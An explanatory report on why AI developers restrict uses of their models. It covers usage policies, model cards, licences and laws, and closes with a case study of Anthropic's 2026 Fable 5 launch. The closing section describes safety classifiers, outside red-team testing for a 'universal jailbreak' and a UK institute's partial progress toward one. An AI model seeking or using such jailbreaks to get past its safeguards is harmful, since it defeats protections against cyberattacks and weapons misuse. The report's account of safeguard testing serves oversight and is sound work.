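# Recording the reasons for restrictions on how AI models may be used

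## What is a deployment restriction, and what reasons can lie behind one?

A deployment restriction is a limit that an AI model's developer sets on who may use the model, where, for what purpose, or with which abilities enabled. Such limits are common. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 distinct prohibitions across the policies of 30 developers, covering uses from malware to medical advice. A developer may set a limit because the model does the task badly, because the law requires it, because the use would cost too much to support, or for some other reason. Developers often publish the limit without the reason.

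The guess matters most to deployers and auditors. Deployers are companies or public bodies that build a product or service on another developer's model, and they need to know what a limit covers. Auditors are outside parties that check a developer's claims about a model or its safeguards, and they need to know what a limit is meant to achieve.

### The forms a restriction takes

A developer's control over how people use its model depends on how it releases the model. If it hosts the model on its own servers, customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor or refuse those requests and cut customers off. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download this "open-weight" model and run it without the developer seeing how they use it.

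The most familiar restriction is a clause in a usage policy (also called an acceptable use policy), the document that lists what customers may not do. Klyman explains that developers make these lists binding by writing them into their terms of service or model licences. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, customers may not use its Claude models to decide or suggest whom to arrest or what sentence to impose. Other clauses set conditions. A customer may use Claude to screen job applicants only if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant learns that AI played a part.

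Developers can also state restrictions in a model card, a short document that accompanies a released model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed these cards and included a field for "out-of-scope" uses, modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. One of its sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model card is not a contract, as Klyman points out, and developers seldom refer to it in their licences or terms. Ignoring an out-of-scope entry is therefore risky but does not by itself breach an agreement.

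Licences can also carry restrictions. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates the company's usage policy and requires any firm with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models (copied in the database ScanCode LicenseDB) withholds rights to the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. These terms apply to particular releases. According to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), an entry from an automated tracker, Meta dropped both the user threshold and the EU exclusion from the terms of its hosted service in July 2026.

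Anthropic refuses service in certain countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the refusal to firms more than half owned by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the firms operate.

Vetted-access programmes loosen a restriction for approved applicants. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and it may also write contracts with government customers that tailor use restrictions to their mission. The terms a particular customer has agreed to can therefore differ from the public usage policy.

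Finally, a developer can screen requests or answers with a classifier, a separate program that can block or reroute them. A classifier works regardless of what the user has agreed to, and it imposes no obligation of its own. Anthropic tells users that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". For example, a security engineer testing her own company's network may be blocked even though she is following the policy.

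Contractual restrictions may be only weakly binding. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that a licence normally rests on copyright, and that developers probably hold no copyright in model weights or outputs. Even a valid contract binds only those who deal with the company, not a stranger who finds a model's output online. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction over these terms. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, show a further weakness in restrictions on open-weight models, using Alibaba's Qwen as an example. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen but mentions it in neither the model cards nor the licences, and it releases most Qwen models under Apache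 2.0, a standard open-source licence whose broad grant of rights leaves little room for limits on use.

How strictly a developer restricts a use can depend on how the model is distributed. OpenAI offers its speech recognition model Whisper both as a hosted service and as a free download. Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses on the hosted service, while the model card for the download only recommends against them. The model is equally accurate in both forms, so the difference in wording probably reflects how much control OpenAI has over each. Fortune (2024) reported that medical centres were rushing to transcribe consultations with Whisper-based tools despite the recommendation.

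### Four familiar reasons, and two that they miss

The form of a restriction, then, is a poor guide to its reason. Four types of reason come readily to mind.

Capability weakness means that the model does the task too badly or unreliably for the use. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) studied 265 documents that accompany open models and found that developers rule uses out either because they did not design the model for them or because they judge the stakes too high. These reasons are connected, because how reliable a model must be depends on what is at stake. An error rate that nobody minds in meeting notes may be intolerable in a drug prescription.

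A legal requirement exists when a law, order or licence condition obliges the developer to restrict the use. Klyman gives the clear example of Baidu and DeepSeek, which forbid content that subverts state power in words that draw directly on Chinese regulatory guidance. By contrast, the common clause telling users to obey the law restates users' own duties, and a developer may include it with no legal obligation to do so.

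Some restrictions are business choices, made for reasons of cost, capacity, competition, liability or reputation. Bans on using a model to build a rival product are one example. Meta's threshold of 700 million users is probably another, since the size of a customer's audience has no obvious effect on how well or safely the model works.

The remaining familiar type of reason is precaution, where harm is possible but not shown and the developer restricts the use until it knows more. Microsoft's model card for its small language model Phi-2 lists "direct adoption for production tasks without evaluation" as out of scope, a restriction a developer could write without having seen the model fail.

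A fifth reason is demonstrated hazard: tests or incidents show that the model can do or enable serious harm in the restricted use. A ban on writing malicious software, for example, is hardly needed unless the model writes it well. Henderson and Lemley mention incidents of this sort. OpenAI found foreign adversaries using its systems in disinformation campaigns, and people have modified openly available image generators to produce intimate images of others without their consent. Demonstrated hazard differs from precaution because the evidence already shows the danger, whereas a precaution can end once somebody runs the missing tests. One could still stretch precaution to include these cases, since the developer is also acting to prevent future harm. Demonstrated hazard differs even more from capability weakness, because a better model strengthens the case for a restriction based on hazard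 and weakens the case for one based on weakness.

The other gap appeared in a public dispute in February 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defended two limits on different grounds. He wrote that current AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve their reliability. This limit rests mainly on a capability weakness, and Amodei allowed that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He conceded that some of it may be legal, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant,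 and he worried that powerful AI would be too good at assembling such records. This second limit is an ethical commitment, because the developer considers the use wrong even if it is lawful and the model does it well.

The department disputed the premise. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance is illegal, according to Common Dreams. If Parnell is right, the limit repeats the law and the department loses nothing by accepting it, whereas if Amodei is right, the limit goes beyond the law and rests on Anthropic's judgement alone. A sceptic might attribute the limit to concern for reputation and so class it as a business choice. President Trump responded to Anthropic's position by ordering the federal government to stop working with the company, as Fortune (2026) reported. This is some evidence that Anthropic's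 commitment is real, but it is weak because a reputation for principle can also win customers.

Six types of reason are enough for most purposes, but a single restriction may have reasons of several types. In explaining its regional block, Anthropic cited legal, regulatory and security risks, the danger that Chinese firms would use Claude to train competing models, and its commitment to democratic interests. If any one of these reasons would be enough for the developer, the restriction would remain even if another no longer applied. Some clauses are hard to classify. Anthropic forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" and gives no reason alongside the clause. The reason could be an ethical commitment, a precaution in case models can suffer, or a wish to discourage cruelty in general.

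The type of reason behind a restriction matters because each type calls for different evidence and leads the restriction to end in a different way. The event that would justify removing or loosening a restriction is called its lifting condition.

| Reason type | What evidence would support it | What would lift the restriction | Who can waive it | What a deployer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability weakness | Error rates or failures on the task, under realistic conditions | A model version that passes the same tests | The developer, perhaps on condition of human review | The model may also fail at similar tasks; the use may be perfectly legal |
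| Legal requirement | The text of the law, order or licence condition, and where it applies | Repeal, amendment or a change of jurisdiction | Only an authority with the legal power to grant an exemption | Nothing about quality; rivals under the same law probably face the same limit |
| Business choice | Costs, capacity, contract terms or legal advice on liability | A new price, more capacity or a change of strategy | The developer, by negotiation | Little about quality or safety; a separate contract may solve the problem |
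| Precaution | A plausible route to harm, and a list of the tests still missing | Completed tests with acceptable results | The developer, for example for a monitored trial | The risk is unknown, and the deployer's own tests may help to settle it |
| Demonstrated hazard | Test results or incidents in which the model did or enabled harm | Safeguards that withstand attack, or better defences in the world outside | The developer, for vetted users, unless a law also applies | The model is strong at the task, and a stronger one may bring tighter limits |
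| Ethical commitment | A stated principle that the developer also follows when it is costly | A change in the developer's moral view, or in the facts that made the use wrong | The developer's leadership, if anyone | Better test scores will not help; another developer may allow the use |

### One sentence, four meanings

Suppose a company sells a speech transcription model whose only published restriction is "Not for emergency call centres." A breakdown service wants to use the model to transcribe calls from stranded motorists. The service isn't an emergency call centre, but it resembles one. Whether the restriction should worry the service depends on the reason for it, which the company hasn't given.

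If the company wrote the line because the model makes errors on noisy audio, the breakdown service should worry a good deal, since its callers stand beside motorways. A firm that transcribes dictation in quiet offices could ignore the warning, and a later version of the model trained on noisy recordings might make it unnecessary for everybody.

Now suppose that a telecoms law in the company's home country requires special certification for any equipment that handles emergency calls. The breakdown service can go ahead because the law doesn't cover it. A real emergency centre would still need certified equipment, no matter how good its microphone was or how accurately the model handled noisy audio.

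Perhaps the company does not guarantee that its servers will stay up. This is a business choice, but a serious one, since an outage during an emergency could lead to a death. The breakdown service can probably manage through ten minutes of downtime if its staff can take notes by hand. An emergency centre might negotiate a contract with guaranteed service, or run the model on its own machines if the company allows it.

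The company may instead have ruled out emergency calls because it never tested the model on them. In that case, neither the company nor the breakdown service knows how well the model would handle roadside calls. The service could find out by running the model on a few hundred of its own recorded calls, and the result might interest the company too.

The real model card for OpenAI's *Whisper* is more informative than the invented line, but it leaves one reason unclear. OpenAI recommends against use in high-risk domains because "flaws in accuracy" can lead to bad outcomes, which is a capability weakness. It then describes the use of Whisper to classify people as "not only not evaluated but also not appropriate". A deployer who wanted to sort callers by mood could run the missing evaluation, but the use would still be "not appropriate", and OpenAI does not explain whether that refers to the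 model's design or to the ethics of inferring human attributes from a voice.

### The question in dispute

A developer could settle such doubts by keeping a rationale record, a written entry that gives the reason for a restriction, the evidence behind it, the person or team responsible for it and the condition for lifting it. This proposal raises three questions: whether the developer should write the reason down at all, even if only its own staff will read it; whether auditors should see the record; and whether the public should see it.

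How much a developer can disclose about a restriction may depend on the type of reason and who receives it. Publishing evidence of a demonstrated hazard might help an attacker, but an auditor could read it under a duty of confidence. A legal requirement is usually public already, so naming the law reveals little. Disclosing a business reason may embarrass the company without endangering anyone. A deployer may need only the type of reason and the condition for lifting the restriction, not the evidence behind them.

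## What do developers say about their reasons, and what does the law require?

Developers publish some of their reasons in blog posts and system cards, but rarely beside the restrictions they explain. Several laws now require developers to publish their restrictions, but these laws require very little explanation.

### What the variety between policies shows

Klyman's survey of usage policies is the broadest, and it covers policies as of April 2024. Klyman read the binding terms of 30 developers line by line and counted a prohibition only if its wording closely matched the category. More than 40 of the resulting 127 categories concern content that may be illegal, such as fraud, defamation and malware. Klyman takes this as a sign that developers want to limit their liability. Restrictions that protect the developer's business were also common. Sixteen developers barred customers from building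 a competing service, and another six barred them from training a model on the outputs.

The policies differed beyond this common ground. Anthropic's contained 69 of the categories, OpenAI's contained 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained only 6. Eight developers restricted medical advice and seven restricted weapons. Nine start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, banned political content such as campaign material, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. AI21 Labs banned customers from automatically posting its models' text where more than 100 people might read it. A reader of these policies cannot tell whether the developers had different evidence about their models, faced different laws or had lawyers who drafted them differently.

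Some differences between the policies are only differences in wording. All 30 policies ban unlawful content, so a developer whose policy does not mention malware may still forbid it. Similarities can also come from copied wording. BigCode, BigScience and Databricks agreed on more than 90 percent of the categories, and Klyman notes that open-weight developers often reuse standard licences. A developer that copies a clause from such a licence may not share, or even know, any reason the original drafter had for it.

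Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation and only 21 explicitly banned child abuse material. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. He may be right, but the counts are weak evidence. Child abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so the general ban on unlawful content already covers it, whereas much misinformation is legal and is covered only if a policy names it.

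Changes to a developer's restrictions are as hard to interpret as differences between developers' restrictions. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Outsiders could see the deletion, but they could not tell whether OpenAI made it because of better test results, a change of moral view or something else.

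### Ten restrictions in the policies of late 2026

The four largest American developers now handle reasons differently. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, group most prohibitions under short statements of principle. Anthropic states a general aim of preventing real-world harm and gives a more specific reason for one group of rules, those on high-risk uses. The current version of its policy took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) asks users to use its models responsibly, legally and safely, then lists the prohibitions. Meta has no single usage policy, but sets terms for its hosted service and separate policies for its downloadable Llama models. ConductAtlas copied the August 2026 version of the hosted-service terms.

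OpenAI's principles are reasons of a sort, but each one covers many restrictions. The principle "Everyone has a right to safety and security" introduces a list of restrictions that includes weapons development, real-money gambling and unsolicited safety testing of OpenAI's own systems. These three presumably have different grounds, and different facts would justify lifting each one.

The table below covers ten restrictions. None of the four companies labels its restrictions by type, so the last column is inferred from the wording and scope of the clauses.

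| Restricted use | Reason given beside the restriction | Reason types that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice without professional review | Anthropic: possible effects on a person's health. OpenAI: the general right to safety | Capability weakness, precaution, legal requirement |
| Legal advice without professional review | Anthropic: possible effects on a person's legal rights. OpenAI: the general right to safety | Capability weakness, precaution, legal requirement |
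| Automated decisions on jobs, credit, housing and the like | Anthropic: protection of the individual. OpenAI: people's ability to run their own lives | Precaution, ethical commitment |
| Weapons | OpenAI: the general right to safety. Anthropic: none | Demonstrated hazard, ethical commitment, legal requirement |
| Surveillance | OpenAI: a general right to privacy. Anthropic and Google: none | Ethical commitment, legal requirement |
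| Inferring people's emotions | OpenAI: a general right to privacy. Anthropic: none | Legal requirement in the EU; elsewhere unclear |
| Political campaigning | OpenAI: people's ability to make decisions about their communities | Business choice, ethical commitment |
| Training rival models | OpenAI: safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Anthropic and Meta's terms: none | Business choice, precaution |
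| Use in unsupported countries | Anthropic: none. Meta's terms: none for its own list of countries, though they cite sanctions separately | Legal requirement, business choice |
| Reselling access to the model | None | Business choice, precaution |

**Medical and legal advice.** Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical or legal advice before an individual relies on it. It explains that such uses can affect someone's health, legal rights or finances, and that it intends the requirements to protect individuals. This reason covers the stakes but not how often Claude gets a diagnosis wrong, so it leaves open whether a more accurate model would need less review.

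Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers to use the hosted Gemini models "in clinical practice" or to provide medical advice. Google warns users of the consumer app that Gemini may provide inaccurate information and tells them not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice, in a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The risk of inaccuracy might also explain the rule for developers. However, ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* reports that Google also rules out deployments that fall under medical device regulation, which suggests a legal reason. A start-up with a very accurate diagnostic tool would want to know which reason applies, because the tool's accuracy would address the first concern but the start-up would need regulatory clearance to address the second.

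OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement, wording that some readers mistook for a ban on health and legal answers. The 2026 version applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, so it does not cover a user who asks ChatGPT about her own rash. The new wording makes the scope clearer but does not give the reason for the restriction. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) explains all of that month's changes together, as a way to keep the rules from being too restrictive and to strengthen protections for users.

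*OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, observes that such clauses align with new state laws, including California's AB 3030 on AI-written messages to patients. But AB 3030 imposes duties on clinics and other health providers, so it does not require OpenAI to include the clause.

**High-stakes decisions.** Anthropic requires human review when a company uses Claude to decide on matters such as credit, insurance or employment. It waives the review for certain decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A mistake in those cases costs the insurer or the state money but leaves the individual no worse off. The waiver therefore supports Anthropic's stated reason for the rule, which is to protect individuals. It would make little sense if Anthropic's concern were that Claude makes too many mistakes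 of any kind. Google's rule is similarly limited to automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights".

Anthropic has explained these rules differently before. In its August 2025 post *Usage policy update*, it justified them by "public welfare and social equity implications" and limited them to outputs that consumers see, exempting dealings between businesses. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, including an employer who ranks job applicants internally. Both explanations are plausible, but the 2025 post did not warn deployers that the scope might widen.

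OpenAI forbids customers to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits the same practice with the same exceptions. Anthropic forbids systems that use biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race, trade union membership and sexual orientation, and its list matches another prohibition in Article 5. Neither company mentions the Act beside these clauses. But OpenAI's changelog has an entry for 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 began to apply, about clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws", so the Act is very probably the source.

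In the EU, then, these clauses reflect legal requirements. Both companies apply them worldwide, so they must have another reason for applying them outside the EU. A uniform policy may be simpler to run, or the companies may think the practices are wrong everywhere. Anthropic's emotion rule is broader than the Act's because it isn't limited to workplaces and schools, which slightly favours the ethical explanation. A deployer in Brazil cannot find out whether the rule would remain if European law changed.

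Meta ties part of its weapons restriction for Llama to named statutes. Microsoft's *Model specific terms*, which pass Meta's conditions on to customers, cite the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. A reader can look up these statutes and see what would have to change for that reason to no longer apply. Anthropic's clause is much longer and also covers conventional arms, including software for targeting and fire control, but it includes no reason. Google's policy does not explicitly ban weapons, although its bans on illegal activity and violence would cover many of the same uses.

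In a February 2026 statement, Amodei gave reliability as a reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. This reason is more specific than anything in the usage policy, but it covers only a small part of what the clause forbids. For example, the statement does not explain why a hunting rifle manufacturer may not use Claude to work on a trigger mechanism.

OpenAI lists its ban on political campaigning and lobbying alongside its bans on fraud and deceit, under the principle that people should be able to make decisions about their lives and communities. That principle explains a ban on campaigns that deceive voters better than it explains why a volunteer can't get help with an honest leaflet, which the clause also prohibits. OpenAI might have chosen the broader ban to protect its reputation or to look neutral, but it doesn't mention either reason.

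Anthropic dropped its own blanket ban in 2025 and now targets deceptive or disruptive conduct. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that the company attributed its changes to user feedback. This helps explain why the ban ended but does little to explain why Anthropic had adopted it.

OpenAI gives a specific reason for restricting the use of its outputs to train rival models. It argues that capable models need safeguards in proportion to their risks, and that training a model on OpenAI's outputs can transfer abilities without the safeguards. This is a serious argument, but it does not match the scope of the clause, which bars training only for models that customers intend as "alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. The ban therefore covers a small, harmless chatbot that competes with ChatGPT but may not cover a powerful specialist model that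 competes with nothing OpenAI sells.

OpenAI described the November 2026 text as a clarification of existing restrictions, and in Klyman's data it was already among the 16 developers that barred competing services in April 2024. The safety argument is absent from the 2025 usage policy. So OpenAI probably either adopted the restriction for business reasons and added a precautionary reason later, or had both reasons from the start and stated neither. The narrow scope is defensible, since a ban on all training would stop thousands of firms from building simple tools such as spam filters. But a customer who asks for an exception cannot know whether to offer better safeguards or a promise not to compete.

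Anthropic forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's outputs without its permission. It lists this rule among abuses of its platform and gives no reason for it. The terms of Meta's hosted service forbid training competing models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred training other models, but that licences from Llama 3.1 onwards allow it if the new model's name begins with "Llama". This condition suggests that Meta's interest was commercial, since a name would not make an unsafe model safer.

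**Unsupported countries.** Meta requires users of its hosted service to comply with American, European, British and UN sanctions and with export controls, and correctly identifies this as a legal requirement. A separate clause forbids use anywhere not listed in Meta's own geographic policy, but the terms give no reason for this. Google also limits its developer service to available regions. Anthropic's usage policy refers to a list of supported regions without explaining it. Anthropic gives the legal, security and competitive reasons described earlier only in its 2025 announcement.

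Meta's exclusion of EU companies from the multimodal Llama models is the best example of a restriction with a clear scope but an unclear reason. Meta's FAQ answers four questions about it. An American company may sell a product containing the models to European customers, and staff in its European office may even work on the product. Since European consumers may use the finished products, the reason can hardly be the quality of the models or a danger to those consumers. This suggests that Meta wanted to avoid some legal risk in licensing the models to European firms, but this is a guess. Meta has since released another multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Companies still using Llama 4 might benefit from knowing whether the original concern still applies.

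**Reselling access.** OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. ConductAtlas recorded a similar change in September 2026, when Meta stopped developers from reselling access through aggregators and gateways. Anthropic also prohibits unauthorised resale. None of the three companies explains the restriction alongside the clause. A reseller makes it harder to trace abuse and easier for a rival to collect outputs in bulk, and it can also undercut the developer's prices. An honest reseller could solve the tracing problem by keeping good records of its customers, but that would not help if the developer's real objection were to the reseller's prices.

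OpenAI publishes something close to conditions for lifting some of its restrictions. It says it may grant exceptions for uses that benefit society, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Google also allows for exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. These passages help an applicant prepare a request, but they would help more if the applicant knew what the restriction was for.

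### Where developers argue for their safeguards

Developers explain their restrictions much better when they believe a model may be close to enabling mass casualties. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. These included classifiers to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic's announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), called the step "precautionary and provisional". The company had been able to rule out that earlier models crossed its danger threshold. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model crossed it.

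The accompanying system card gave evidence from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the help of Claude Opus 4 and others with only the internet. The plans made with the model scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic judged this close enough to its threshold to justify the ASL-3 protections. It also said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Together, the announcement and the card give a reason type, evidence and a lifting condition, which is most of what a rationale record would contain.

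OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), it treated the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which its internal rules require special safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a "precautionary approach".

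OpenAI repeated the formula almost word for word in its card for GPT-5 in August 2025. In February 2026, it extended the approach to cybersecurity in the card for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, again because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The consistency makes the cards easy to compare, but when a developer attaches the same sentence to increasingly capable models, readers cannot tell whether the evidence is still missing or the company has stopped looking for it. The formula also hides how strong the reasons for caution are. "We have not tested this" and "our tests came close to the limit" are both precautionary reasons, but the second should worry an auditor much more.

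The cards cover few restrictions. Their detailed arguments concern the few catastrophic risks defined in the companies' safety frameworks, and the classifiers that guard against them. A deployer cannot learn from the cards why OpenAI prohibits gambling or why Anthropic prohibits erotic chat. Those clauses may need less evidence, but the companies could still give a reason for each in a sentence.

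### What the Transparency Index measures

Researchers led from Stanford University compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose. According to an earlier version of Klyman's study, all ten companies in the 2023 edition disclosed which uses they permitted, restricted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

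The last figure concerns the explanation a user receives when a company acts against her, for example by suspending her account. "You broke the rule on malware" would count, even though it doesn't explain why the rule exists. A company could therefore earn full marks on restrictions in the 2023 index without giving a reason for any of them.

The average score fell to about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. Changes in the indicators and in the companies covered account for some of the fall, but the scores are still evidence that developers have become less open in general. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These totals combine many subjects, including training data, computing power and the effects of models on society, so they cannot show how often developers explain their restrictions.

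### What the law requires

Governments first asked developers to list their restrictions. In commitments to the White House that 16 companies had adopted by 2024, developers promised to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and any model limitations that affect those domains. Reporting these limitations comes close to giving a reason for a restriction, at least where the reason is a weakness in the model's capabilities. But the commitments were voluntary, and Klyman points out that they did not require any company to restrict any particular use. China's guidance of February 2024, the source of the wording that Baidu and DeepSeek use, went further by specifying 31 safety risks that developers must address in their prohibitions.

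The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the high-risk systems that companies may build on them. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to draw up documentation for regulators (Annex XI) and give information to companies that integrate the model (Annex XII). Both annexes require developers to include the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policies, but not the reasons for any restrictions. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

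Annex XI does require the developer to describe the key design choices it made in building and training the model, "including the rationale and assumptions made". That description may cover some restrictions on use, for instance if the developer removed dangerous biology texts from the training data and also restricts questions about the subject. But the duty is limited to how the developer built the model, and the description goes to regulators who request it. Annex XII does not entitle companies building on the model to see it.

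In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply, with a standard documentation form. The form has one space for a link to the usage policy and another for either the intended uses or the uses that the developer restricts beyond those already prohibited by EU or international law. If a developer carefully fills in the second option, readers can see which restrictions go beyond the law, but they can't tell the other five types of reason apart. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models are expected to justify their decision to proceed despite the remaining risks. A company therefore has to explain why it is releasing a model, but has less to explain if it restricts the model more than necessary.

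Article 13 contains the fullest duty to inform users, but it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They must give their customers instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These instructions would often reveal a capability weakness or a hazard behind a limit on use, but not a business reason. The provider is often the company that built the product, which may have received only the usage policy from the model's developer.

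The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to tell a user why it removed her post. The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to explain the restrictions in their usage policies.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. When releasing a new model, these developers must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, listing the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. They must disclose these restrictions but need not explain them. The words "generally applicable" also allow for private terms with individual customers, such as the tailored government contracts that Anthropic mentions.

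Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so the grounds for a safeguard against biological weapons may well become public. They must publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. A developer that withholds part of a document, for example to protect a trade secret or public safety, must describe the nature of the omission and justify it as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. California's legislators evidently thought that companies could explain why they withheld something without revealing it. They did not apply this procedure to restrictions on use, though it would also suit a restriction whose evidence is too dangerous to publish.

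**New York's RAISE Act**, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A good framework should explain the main safeguards against catastrophic harm, but a developer could fulfil both duties without explaining why customers may not use its model for political campaigning or resell access to it.

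Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor may see confidential evidence, but can only examine reasons that somebody has written down or still remembers. The audits begin in 2028, and their usefulness for examining developers' reasons will depend partly on whether developers have started keeping records by then.

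## What did the launch of Claude Fable 5 show about mixed reasons?

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable AI model available to the public. Within three weeks, the company and the US government had restricted it for reasons involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, competition, computing capacity and export control. Anthropic explained some of these restrictions well. For others, it gave two reasons that would stop applying under different conditions. The government said very little about its own restrictions.

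### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies and institutions. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Anthropic warned the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that distributing it more widely would be unsafe. Sceptics suggested that calling the model "too dangerous to release" might be good marketing, or that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve everybody.

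The evidence is strongest for the cyber risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its less restricted version. On tests such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude model then on general sale, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview must also have been well ahead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's choice of recipients is also consistent with this concern. It invited companies that maintain critical software to join Project Glasswing so that they could repair vulnerabilities before attackers found them.

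The evidence for a shortage of computing power comes from June rather than April. Anthropic wrote in its launch post for Fable 5 that it expected very high demand and would remove the model from subscription plans after 22 June unless capacity allowed an extension. Mythos Preview had also cost more than twice as much per token as Fable 5, which suggests it was expensive to run. But Anthropic managed the June shortage with prices and an end date for subscription access, and it could have done the same in April, so a shortage does not explain why it chose cyber defenders.

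The marketing theory is harder to test, since a warning can be both true and good for business. Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares shortly before it launched Fable 5, so it had a reason to impress investors. But it also gave up about two months of general sales.

Anthropic did give a condition for lifting the April restriction. It hoped to offer models this capable to all its users once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and on 9 June it announced that it had them. If capacity was also a reason for the restriction, better safeguards alone would not have been enough to end it, and a customer waiting for access would have wanted to know that.

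### What Anthropic explained at the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners with some safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 to everyone with extra classifiers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 and the user receives a notice. When the request comes from a company's own software, Anthropic by default blocks it and returns a coded reason.

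Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials ran into a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the test, and Mythos 5 scored 88%.

In the launch post, Anthropic gives reasons for three groups of classifiers. The cybersecurity group addresses a demonstrated hazard, since Anthropic's tests had shown that models of this class could find and exploit vulnerabilities and carry out several stages of an attack. Anthropic also published evidence that the safeguard worked. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks, and outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a prompting method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one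 in a brief first test.

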